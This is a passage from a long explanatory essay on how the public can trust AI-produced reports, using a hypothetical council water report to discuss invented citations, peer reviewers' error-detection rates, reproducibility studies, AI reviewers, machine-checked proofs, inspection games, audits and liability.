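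People also tend to check only when something looks wrong. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), Lee, Ward and colleagues watched 20 people with no training in data analysis make charts with ChatGPT. Of the 60 sessions, 26 produced a chart that was hard or impossible to use, a false conclusion, or both, but the researchers counted only three attempts to verify the data. People may be even less suspicious of a polished document. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with its AI system Claude. Users checked facts 3.7 percentage points less often when Claude was producing something like a document or a program, though they may have checked some of this work elsewhere. A council that receives a long, well-formatted engineering report is in a similar position, and a plausible corrosion rate will not look wrong to any of its members.

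### Who finds invented citations

AI systems sometimes invent books, articles and court cases, and anyone with a library catalogue or legal database can find this out in minutes. Invented citations are therefore a good test of whether professionals carry out even the easiest checks.

In July 2025 the Australian government published a report on its welfare compliance system, which it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to write. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book he had never heard of, supposedly written by a colleague of his on a subject outside her field. He found about 20 errors, including other invented references and a made-up quotation from a judge, and alerted the press. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an AI system, and refunded part of the fee.

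Neither Deloitte's review nor the department's had caught the errors. Specialists in welfare law were likely to read a report on the welfare system, so Rudge's discovery was not pure luck. But nobody had assigned him to check the report, and he became suspicious because he happened to know the supposed author's work. If the invented book had been attributed to someone he didn't know, he might not have noticed.

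Courts have something closer to a routine check, because each side pays a lawyer to find fault with the other's argument. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a passenger's lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find them and told the judge, who fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000. By the end of 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 cases worldwide in which courts dealt with material invented by AI systems. His count excludes any inventions that nobody noticed.

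Some false citations get past the opposing lawyers. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court found in 2025 that 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in a lawyer's opening brief were false. It fined the lawyer $10,000 but gave nothing to the opposing lawyers, who had not noticed the problem until the court raised it. In another Californian case that year, a retired judge found a brief persuasive, looked up the decisions it cited to learn more, and found that some did not exist. In Georgia, a trial judge signed a divorce order that relied on invented cases. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and the higher court cancelled the order. If she had not appealed, the invented cases would probably have stayed in the order.

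### What would get the water report checked

The wife in Georgia had a great deal at stake and a reason to look for faults in the order. Opposing lawyers also have a reason to look for faults, and they are paid to do it. The residents have plenty at stake too, but it is spread over ten years, and no opponent of the council is obliged to read the report. They could create such an opponent by asking the council to pay for an engineer chosen by its critics. This would also remove the volunteer's dilemma, since checking the report would be one named person's job.

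Making the check easier would help more than inviting more people to do it. In Diekmann's model with ten engineers, reducing the effort of checking from a tenth of the benefit to a hundredth lowers the chance that nobody checks from 7.7% to 0.6%. If the effort stays at a tenth, inviting 90 more engineers raises that chance to 9.8%.

AI systems are already making some checks much cheaper. In January 2026 OpenSSL's developers fixed 12 security flaws, all of which the company Aisle had found with an AI system. Some were more than 25 years old, so even the scrutiny that followed Heartbleed had missed them. A resident could likewise have a different company's AI system check the water report and its data for a few dollars, which may be less than a check is worth to her alone. She still couldn't judge its objections, but she could send the council's engineer three specific questions about corrosion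 rates, which would take far less than three weeks to answer.

This works only while the engineer has time to read what people send. In January 2026, the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws because people were sending so many worthless ones written with AI. If hundreds of residents send the council AI-written objections, the one that matters may go unread.

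Making a check easy also does not ensure that anyone will do it, as Pew's searchers showed with links they could easily have opened. Automatic checks avoid this problem. A court could run every brief through a program that looks up each citation when a lawyer files it, and a government department could do the same with a consultant's report before paying for it. Such a program would have caught the invented book in Deloitte's report. But if it only confirmed that sources exist, it would still accept a real book that does not support the claim.

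## How many errors expert checkers catch

Even someone who checks can miss a mistake, as OpenSSL's reviewer did with Heartbleed. It is hard to measure how often this happens because usually nobody knows how many mistakes there were to find. Researchers therefore plant errors in a document, send it to specialists and count how many of the planted errors they report.

### Planted errors in medical papers

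In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues wrote a paper about a fictitious trial of a migraine drug, put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to all 262 reviewers for the journal Annals of Emergency Medicine. The 203 who replied missed about two-thirds of the major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports mentioned an average of two weaknesses each. Reviewers who had to sign their reports found no more than those who didn't, and hiding the authors' names made no difference to the number found either.

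The largest of these experiments involved 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a leading medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent each reviewer three papers, one at a time, with nine major and five minor errors in each. On average the reviewers found 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors, or about 30% per paper. Some received face-to-face training or a self-teaching package after the first paper, but this had only a slight effect. According to ASAPbio, a group that promotes changes in scientific publishing, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

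*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a survey of trials, reports that reviewers spent an average of just under two hours per paper in the one trial that measured their time. An engineer who spends three weeks on the water report may well catch more than 30% of its errors.

### Reviewers who stop early

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed a paper containing eight errors for the BMJ, apparently the one Godlee and colleagues used. In a letter to Times Higher Education, Greenhalgh recalls telling the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws, listing three, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, which they never requested. Greenhalgh is sure that many other reviewers would also have rejected the paper in a quick paragraph and gone back to work. If so, the experiment's count of missed errors includes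 some that reviewers saw but didn't list, or had no reason to look for.

This is a fair complaint, because an editor needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper. But it doesn't seem to explain most of the low scores, since the reviewers who recommended rejection were the ones with a reason to stop early, and they listed more errors than the others. In Baxt's experiment, reviewers who wanted to reject the paper identified 39% of the major errors, those who wanted revisions 30%, and those who wanted to accept it 17%. Schroter and colleagues found the same pattern. The error that reviewers noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of those who did not.

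Greenhalgh's objection shows that the averages understate what the stricter reviewers could have found, but it does little to defend the lenient reviewers, who are the only ones who let a bad paper through. In Baxt's experiment, 82 of the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation did not recommend rejection.

The experiments may even overstate how well reviewers stop faulty work. A reviewer of a paper with nine major errors has nine chances to notice that something is wrong. If the reviewer has an independent 30% chance of catching each error, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96%. But if the water report's only fault is a wrong corrosion rate, the engineer has just one chance to notice it.

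### Errors that nobody planted

Real errors might be easier to find than planted ones, since researchers can make planted errors as subtle as they like. *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) tested this with a published study of stem cells for heart failure. The study contained 39 discrepancies, meaning statements that could not all be true. For example, it reported that 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a condition, which would be 36.2 people.

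Cole and colleagues asked 260 volunteers to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures. The volunteers missed 95.3% of them, and 62% found none. Nobody noticed that one table implied that a patient had scored −24.8 on a scale from 1 to 4.

Half of the volunteers were medical students, and the typical reader spent about 20 minutes, so experts doing a proper review should do better. But even volunteers who had published research and spent at least the typical time found only 11.5% of the discrepancies. They also had an advantage over ordinary readers, because the researchers had told them what to look for. The study had already received more scrutiny than most, since the journal had a statistician review it again after critics complained, and then stood by it.

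The volunteers did better as a group. One found 26 discrepancies, and together they found two that Cole's team had missed. But a group's findings help other readers only if somebody collects and publishes them. Cole and colleagues say that editors assume readers will check for discrepancies, while readers assume editors already have.

Reviewers don't seem to do much better at catching real errors in their ordinary reviewing. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

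### Redoing the research

Reviewers usually see only the finished paper, so they have little chance of catching a mistake in the underlying data or calculations. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, had researchers redo the work. Using three tests, 865 researchers examined claims from papers published in 62 social and behavioural science journals between 2009 and 2018 (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). The results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

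| Test | What it would mean for the water report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility: the same analysis of the same data | Rerunning the AI system's calculations on the same logs | 74% of 143 papers reproduced at least approximately, 54% precisely |
| Robustness: other reasonable analyses of the same data | Asking five engineers to analyse the logs in their own ways | 74% of reanalyses, covering 100 papers, reached the original conclusion |
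| Replicability: the same question with new data | Taking new corrosion readings | 49% of 164 papers replicated |

Reproducing a result can reveal a slip in arithmetic or copying, but repeating a calculation with the wrong corrosion rate will give the same wrong answer. Robustness checks can show that a result depends on a choice another expert would have made differently. In SCORE's checks, only 34% of reanalyses found an effect of nearly the original size, although 74% reached the same conclusion. Replication can also expose data that were misleading from the start. The typical effect in the replications was less than half as large as in the original papers.

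All of these papers had passed peer review, but the replication results don't show that reviewers missed errors in half of them. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) points out that a replication can fail because it was badly designed or differed from the original in an important way. The researchers also chose only positive results to replicate, and some of those will have been flukes that no reviewer could have recognised. The success rate also depended on how success was defined, ranging from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions.

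*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers, so nobody could repeat the original analysis for most of them. If papers without data count as unconfirmed, researchers confirmed the results of only 17.5% of the papers. The rest are not necessarily wrong, but readers have to take their numbers on trust.

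### Whether openness improves the work

When authors had shared both their data and their code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately. When analysts had to rebuild the data from public sources, such as census records, only 38% of papers did. This might be because authors take more care when others can check their work, or because careful authors are more willing to share. In the second case, openness would be a sign of good work without causing it.

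Some of the failures must also be due to wrong guesses, since an analyst without the authors' code can't see exactly what they did. Miske and colleagues could confirm most of the papers that came with code by doing little more than running it. But running the authors' code also repeats any mistakes in it.

Journals that require sharing offer a better test, because careless authors have to share too. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026) reports reproducing more than 85% of the claims in 110 articles from leading journals with this rule. That is close to SCORE's 91%, so SCORE's result is probably not explained much by careful authors being more willing to share, unless careful authors also prefer journals with strict rules. Miske and colleagues found that 65–72% of papers from journals with sharing rules reproduced precisely, compared with 40% from journals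 without them. They call this evidence only suggestive, and most of the journals with rules were in economics and political science, which may differ from other fields in other ways.

None of this shows that openness makes conclusions more likely to be true. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* found no correlation between a result's robustness and the availability of its data. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a summary of SCORE's reproducibility study, also leaves open whether sharing causes better results. So by publishing its data, the council gave the resident some reason to trust the report's arithmetic, but much less reason to trust its forecast.

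### AI reviewers

AI systems can read every line of a paper in minutes, and they catch many planted errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had a range of AI systems check them. The best system caught 71 errors for about 30 cents per paper, and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, which suggests that the gain came from combining systems that miss different errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) report similar results for papers from eight fields in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. Their best system caught 71.6% of planted errors, and six models together caught 83.3%.

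The BMJ reviewers' 30% comes from different papers and errors, so these figures don't show that AI systems are more than twice as good. Detection rates also depend on how difficult the errors are, and Litvak chose that difficulty, making a harder set because the first was too easy to separate the systems. Companies have released stronger models since these tests.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and reported everything they measured. Without these statements, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the one that worked, but no system flagged the gap. This is a serious weakness, because leaving something out is an easy way to mislead on purpose. A checker looking for false sentences would not notice if the water report left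 out that the corrosion tests stopped four years ago.

A checklist may help reviewers because it lists what a paper should include. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that junior researchers using a checklist tool noticed inadequate reporting of trials better than journals' usual process did.

The best system made 512 comments and caught 71 errors, but Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were false alarms. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had people examine 316 mistakes that an AI checker reported in published AI papers, and 263 (83%) were real. The same checker caught 60% of planted errors.

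In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and gave 12 AI systems both the altered and unaltered versions. The best system in each field caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to unaltered papers were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Other AI models made nearly all of these judgments, and the only human check covered a single paper.

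The share of errors caught depends heavily on which system does the checking and how. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, the models caught 61%, 37% and 12% of the errors. One system could look up the papers that an author cited but never did. Another system, Skepthical, was required to retrieve them. It caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%.

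Even a checker that is rarely wrong can be hard for a layperson to use. Skepthical raised about seven objections to each unaltered paper. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported at least one mistake in 99% of 2,500 published papers, with an average of 4.7 per paper, most of them minor. So if a newspaper reports that an AI system found five errors in the water report, the resident learns very little. She still needs an engineer to tell her whether any of them would change the conclusion.

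### Proofs that a machine checks

In mathematics, a machine can catch nearly every invalid step in a proof, including steps a human referee might accept because they look right. Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its small core program accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, earlier results and a few basic assumptions called axioms.

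*Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a Fortune article, reports that the company Axiom Math's checking system found a gap that experts had missed for decades. In a 1976 theorem, the economist Robert Aumann had stated an assumption without proving it. Scott Kominers, who had taught the theorem dozens of times at Harvard, asked colleagues about the gap. They said that the assumption made sense and that Aumann knew it did. These experts were relying on Aumann's reputation for a step they could have checked.

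Axiom Math's largest project was on the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. The original proof is 15,000 pages long, according to Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem*. In 2024 a contributor to an online forum for Lean users thought it would be hopeless to ask people to translate the proof into Lean, and suggested the task as a challenge for AI. In October 2026 Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had translated it in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, but the theorem stands. A count of errors can make specialist work look less reliable than it is, because an argument can contain mistakes and still reach a true conclusion.

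Lean itself can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed it. People can also add their own axioms. Van Doorn's *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019) states the classification of finite simple groups in Lean using an extra axiom that lets the writer leave out proofs. Van Doorn was open about this and wanted only to state the theorem precisely, but with that axiom Lean would accept any claim. Such additions are easy to check for, though. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no gaps.

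The greater risk is that the formal statement does not mean what the public thinks it means. The mathematician John Baez mentions an AI system that appeared to solve a problem posed by Paul Erdős. Somebody had mistranslated the problem into formal language, and the system had found a trivial proof of the faulty version. Lean correctly accepted the proof, but it proved the wrong claim. Rute (2025) warns that contradictory assumptions placed just before a theorem can also make a worthless proof look sound, though he says such tricks have been rare so far.

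How much this matters to a layperson depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Anyone who remembers some school algebra can understand that, even though Anthropic's proof takes 13 million lines of code. The classification includes 26 exceptional groups, each of which needs its own definition, so only specialists can tell whether the formal version is right. But they only have to read the statement and its definitions, which is far less work than checking 15,000 pages of proof.

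The water report has no such proof. Lean could confirm that a filter bed will last ten years if it corrodes at a certain rate, but it could not confirm the rate, which someone has to find by measuring the metal.

### What better detection is worth to the resident

The formula for silence shows how much these differences matter. The table again assumes that 20% of reports are wrong before checking. It compares a known pass with silence in the weak chain, where experts check only half the reports and 80% of findings reach the public.

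| Checker | Detection rate | Chance of error after a known pass | Chance of error after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of Cole's volunteers | 5% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| A BMJ reviewer | 30% | 14.9% | 18.0% |
| Litvak's best AI system | 71% | 6.8% | 15.2% |
| All of Litvak's systems together | 93% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| A perfect checker | 100% | 0% | 13.0% |

These figures assume that each faulty report has one error, that the detection rates carry over to water engineering, and that checkers never object to a sound report. They are only a rough guide, but they suggest that better checkers help residents much more when residents hear the results. In the weak chain, replacing the BMJ reviewer with a perfect checker lowers the chance of error by only five percentage points. If every report got a check and every finding reached the public, the same change would lower it from 14.9% to zero.

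The third assumption is clearly false for AI systems, which flag problems in nearly everything. Somebody has to decide which of the flagged problems matter, and that person will make mistakes too. If an engineer wrongly dismisses a fifth of the real errors that the combined systems find, the detection rate falls from 93% to about 74%, and the chance of error after a pass rises from 1.7% to 6.0%. That is only slightly better than the best single system would achieve if nobody dismissed any of its real findings.

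## Whether the threat of a check keeps producers honest

The firm that runs the AI system may take more care over the water report because it fears an engineer might check it, even if none ever does. Bitcoin's defenders relied on this effect when they argued that the option to verify is enough to keep operators honest.

This gives the resident a reason to believe the report, and that reason doesn't depend on anyone finding errors in it. How good the reason is depends on how often checkers look, which depends on how often they expect to find errors.

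### The inspection game

Game theorists study this problem with inspection games. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), these models began with arms control in the 1960s and now also cover auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

Suppose a firm can gain b by cheating, for example by skipping tests it has promised to run. An inspector examines a share p of all reports and has a probability d of catching the cheat in a dishonest one. If the inspector catches the firm, it loses b and also pays a penalty P. On average, cheating earns the firm

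(1 − pd)b − pdP

while honesty earns it nothing extra. The two are equally good when

p = b / (d(b + P))

The inspector faces a similar choice. Each inspection costs c, and each catch is worth v. If a share q of firms cheat, an inspection is worth qdv on average, so it just pays for itself when

q = c / (dv)

These two rates form the equilibrium. If firms cheated more often than this, the inspector would examine every report and firms would no longer gain from cheating. Cheating never falls to zero, because if firms cheated less often than this, the inspector would stop looking and they could cheat safely.

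If b is 10, P is 40, d is 50%, c is 2 and v is 20, the inspector examines 40% of reports and 20% of firms cheat. The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes. The last column assumes that the public hears about every catch.

| Case | Inspection rate | Cheating rate | Chance that a report with no reported fault is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 40% | 20% | 16.7% |
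| Penalty doubled to 80 | 22% | 20% | 18.2% |
| Detection rate cut to 30% | 67% | 33% | 28.6% |
| Cost of inspecting halved to 1 | 40% | 10% | 8.2% |

Doubling the penalty does not reduce cheating. It lets the inspector check less often, so slightly more of the cheating goes unnoticed. Tsebelis (1989) drew attention to this result in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* and called overlooking it the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". Police respond to drivers, so a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the chance of meeting them as fixed, the way one can with the chance of rain when deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

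The result depends on the inspector being free to adjust and moving at the same time as the firm. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that it holds only in some cases. The result is still a useful warning to a council that announces heavy fines and then spends less on engineers.

A lower detection rate does more damage. At 30%, roughly what the BMJ's reviewers managed, a third of firms cheat even though the inspector examines two-thirds of the reports. With these stakes, a checker who catches fewer than 20% of cheats can't deter anyone, because cheating pays off even if the inspector examines every report. Making checks cheaper, as AI reviewers may do, halves the cheating in the table without any more inspections, because inspecting becomes worthwhile even when cheats are rarer.

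### Promising to inspect

The inspector can do much better by moving first. Avenhaus and colleagues show that an inspector can do this by announcing a strategy and committing to it. If the inspector promises to examine 41% of reports whatever happens, a firm loses money on average by cheating, so a firm that cares only about money will be honest.

The commitment also lowers the public's total loss. If v is the harm that a catch prevents, then without a commitment, undetected cheating does an average of 3.2 in harm per report, and inspections cost another 0.8. With the commitment, the public pays only about 0.8 for inspections. The number of inspections hardly changes, but firms now know that it won't fall when they behave.

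A promise to inspect is hard to keep because once everyone is honest, the inspections find nothing and look like a waste of money. A council that cut them would save money that year, but firms would learn that its promises depend on its budget.

### Audits in Indonesia, Denmark and Brazil

Field experiments show that a believable threat changes behaviour, though by less than the simple model predicts. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with government money. Normally, each project had about a 4% chance of a government audit. After the programme had awarded the money but before building started, Olken told a random selection of villages that auditors would certainly come.

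To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also surveyed local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken built four short test roads to find out how much material normally goes missing without theft. In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of the reported spending on the roads was unaccounted for, compared with 19.2% in villages expecting an audit.

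The engineers took these measurements before the final round of audits. Some villages had already had an audit during construction, but the effect was no different there, which suggests that the threat itself was responsible. The size of the effect is less certain. In one of Olken's analyses of the roads alone, it was 4.8 percentage points, too small to rule out chance, but the estimates that also covered related works, such as drains and retaining walls, were all close to nine points.

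Villages that were certain of an audit still could not account for almost a fifth of the money. One reason may be that an audit rarely led to a serious penalty. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts or badly kept ledgers, which would not prove theft in court. The threat worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimates that it reduced missing spending there to about 6%.

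Officials also responded by giving more project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. Similarly, if an AI firm knew that the engineers inspecting its work always rerun the calculations but never ask which tests are missing, it could do the calculations carefully and neglect the tests.

Olken also tried to get villagers to monitor the projects by sending hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. This reduced the theft of wages but not of materials, perhaps because workers at the meetings wanted their own pay, while better materials would have benefited everybody. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, found that efforts to involve villagers reduced missing spending considerably where no government audit was due, but had no effect where one was. They argue that people monitor less when they can leave it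 to an official auditor. If so, an announced inspection deters producers but also discourages volunteers, and the public gains less than the inspection rate suggests.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested deterrence on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of them and none of the rest. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Some letters said an audit was certain, and others said half of the recipients would be audited. People who received a letter declared more of the income that only they could report, and the certain threat had the larger effect. People audited the year before also declared more, apparently because they now thought the authorities were more likely to catch them.

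Danes hardly ever cheated on income that their employers and banks had already reported to the government. Cheating on such income is almost pointless because a computer can compare the two figures. A town could get some of this protection by having the laboratory that tests its pipes send the results straight to a regulator. The AI firm could not then misreport a reading without contradicting a record it does not control, but there would be no second record to compare with its forecast.

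Brazil comes close to the promise that Avenhaus and colleagues recommend. Since 2003 its government has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery, held alongside the national lottery. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors then spend a week or two examining how each municipality spent federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities being audited for the first time with others that had also been audited before. Those with an earlier audit had committed about 8% fewer acts of corruption. Both groups were already subject to the lottery, so the difference reflects the effect of a past audit, not of the whole programme.

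Each additional audited neighbour also reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with a local AM radio station, but had no detectable effect in those without one. Deterrence therefore depends partly on the press, as does the resident's inference from silence. An AI firm that never hears of an engineer catching anyone likewise has little reason to fear a check.

Avis and colleagues also estimate that raising the legal costs of corruption by 10% would reduce corruption by 9.8%. This is compatible with Tsebelis's argument, despite appearances, because their model assumes that mayors cannot influence the chance of an audit. That assumption is reasonable when audits are assigned by lottery. Harsher penalties therefore help a town more if it has fixed its inspection rate in advance.

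### Mistakes that nobody chose to make

The threat of a penalty would not stop an engineer from reporting a wrong corrosion rate that she sincerely believes. Carelessness can be deterred because it saves effort, and we can treat that saving in the model as the gain from cheating. Suppose 20 of every 100 reports are wrong, 12 because the firm cut corners and eight because of honest mistakes. Perfect deterrence would still leave the eight honest mistakes, which only detection could remove.

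The Brazilian audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as storing medical equipment badly or filling in forms incorrectly. This fits the idea that fear does not prevent honest mistakes. But Avis and colleagues found that mismanagement, unlike corruption, did not make legal action more likely, so officials may instead have had no reason to worry about it. Some might have filled in the forms properly if they had faced penalties for mistakes.

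An AI system's error about a corrosion rate is probably unintended, but the firm decided how thoroughly to test the system and whether an engineer should read the draft. A penalty on the firm can influence those decisions, but it can also make the firm too cautious. If only a false "safe" is punishable, the firm can most easily protect itself by telling every town to build a new plant. The resident could then trust a favourable report more, but the town might pay for a plant it didn't need.

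### Who pays when an AI system is wrong

An AI system has no money or licence to lose, so any penalty has to fall on a person or an organisation. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", as Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* recounts. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline responsible. If the argument had succeeded, the airline would have faced no penalty and had little reason to prevent the next mistake.

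Google's AI summaries falsely linked two German publishers to scams, and according to TBS Graduates' *'Nobody needs AI to search the internet,' German court rules*, the company did not correct them after receiving a formal demand to stop. In *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, Boyd (2026) writes that Google defended itself by pointing to a warning under its results that tells people to double-check what the AI says. A court in Munich ruled against the company in June 2026. Bastian (2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected the argument that users were responsible for checking them.

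Google's defence would have excused errors because readers could check them. Anybody could have looked up the two publishers, but Pew's browsing records suggest that hardly anyone would have. If the option to check were enough to clear the producer of blame, the harm from mistakes would fall on readers who don't check and on the people the summaries are about. ASIS International also reports that only Google can correct the system behind the summaries, and a penalty does the most good when it falls on whoever can prevent the next error.

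TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* says that each violation of the court's order could bring a fine of up to €250,000 or detention for managers. But these sanctions apply if Google repeats the claims the court prohibited, so they give it a stronger reason to fix errors that someone has already proved than to look for new ones. The ruling is also preliminary, and Google said it would appeal.

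The law is less settled in the United States. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from liability for what other people post. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* explains that courts distinguish between hosting posts and helping to create them, which would leave companies less protected when their own AI systems write the falsehood. Future plaintiffs may also argue that a system is a defective product if it predictably generates harmful falsehoods.

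Schneier on Security argues that liability is one of the public's most important ways to demand accuracy, and accepts that some AI services may not survive it. The argument is persuasive for errors whose victims find out. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom a Google summary falsely identified as a sex offender, had good reason to sue, and his case in Ontario was still pending in June 2026. The people harmed by a wrong corrosion rate, however, may not notice for years. They would then have to show that the report was wrong when the firm wrote it, rather than that the council neglected the plant afterwards.

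The firm may have closed by the time a filter bed cracks. In the inspection game, a firm that expects to pay only half of the penalty of 40 will cheat unless the inspector examines more than 67% of reports, up from 40% when it expects to pay in full. Holding the council responsible instead would work poorly, because the members who accepted the report may have left office long before the crack appears. A licensed engineer who signs the report has a reason to look carefully, because they could lose their licence. But an inspector who depends on the producer for work may not report what they find, as happened with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

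The council could bring the penalty forward by writing it into the contract. It could hold back part of the firm's fee, choose reports for outside inspection by public lottery, and keep the money if an inspector finds that the firm skipped a test. The firm would then face a penalty within months, whether or not it still existed in ten years. This would not make an honest forecast more accurate, but the resident could read the contract and watch the lottery without knowing any engineering.

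## Whether paid checkers stay honest

The council chose the engineer who approved the water report, and it pays the engineer's fee. Companies hire their auditors in the same way, and borrowers hire the agencies that rate their debts. Residents, shareholders and lenders rely on the results but have no say in who gets the next job. An engineer who rejects too many reports may lose work from councils.

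A council can also get a favourable verdict without corrupting anyone. Suppose honest engineers each independently pass a bad report 20% of the time. If the council asks three of them and publishes only a pass, a bad report has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one pass. The table assumes that 20% of reports are bad and that engineers always pass sound ones.

| What the council publishes | Chance that a bad report gets this result | Chance that a report with this result is bad |
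|---|---|---|
| A pass from the only engineer it may ask | 20% | 4.8% |
| A pass from any of three engineers | 49% | 10.9% |
| A pass from any of ten engineers | 89% | 18.2% |
| All three verdicts, and all are passes | 0.8% | 0.2% |

In each of the first three cases, the resident sees one signature, and it looks the same every time. Three independent verdicts are very informative when all of them are published, but when the council can hide the unfavourable ones, their independence gives it three chances of a mistake in its favour.

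### When reputation restrains a rater

Rating agencies often reply that misleading people would put them out of business, because nobody would pay for a rating that investors had stopped believing. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model when this is true. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agency studies it and proposes a rating. The issuer (the company selling the investment) pays only if it wants the rating published. If a highly rated investment later defaults, the agency's reputation suffers.

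An agency whose analysis points to a bad investment gains by calling it good if

fee > e × p × R

where e is the chance that the analysis is right, p is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and R is the cost to the agency's reputation. Suppose the fee is $500,000, e is 80% and R is $10 million. If bad investments default 10% of the time, lying costs the agency $800,000 on average, so it tells the truth. In a boom the default rate might fall to 2%. Lying then costs only $160,000, and the agency inflates the rating.

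Booms bring in more investors who take ratings at face value, which makes a high rating worth more to the issuer. Large and regular clients can also compromise a credit rating agency's honesty, since an agency that offends one loses more than a single fee. Bolton and colleagues cite US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that 12 banks arranged 80% of a sample of subprime mortgage deals.

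In the model, investors are often worse off with two competing agencies than with one. Two ratings could give investors more information, but a second agency also lets the issuer shop for a more favorable rating. Bolton and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn, who found that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor.

Making issuers pay before they see the rating removes the agency's reward for inflating it, but an issuer can still keep a rating it dislikes from being published. Bolton and colleagues therefore want agencies to disclose every rating that an issuer requests. They also warn that an agency paid up front, whatever it concludes, has less reason to do careful work, so somebody may need to oversee its methods.

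### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks put thousands of home loans into a pool and sold slices of it to investors. Borrowers' missed payments hit the lowest slice first and reached the top one only after the others had lost everything. This let a rating agency give its highest rating, AAA, to the top slice of a pool of risky loans. Banks then gathered low-rated slices from many pools into new pools, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and sliced these too. Agencies rated much of the result AAA, assuming that the original pools were unlikely to fail together.

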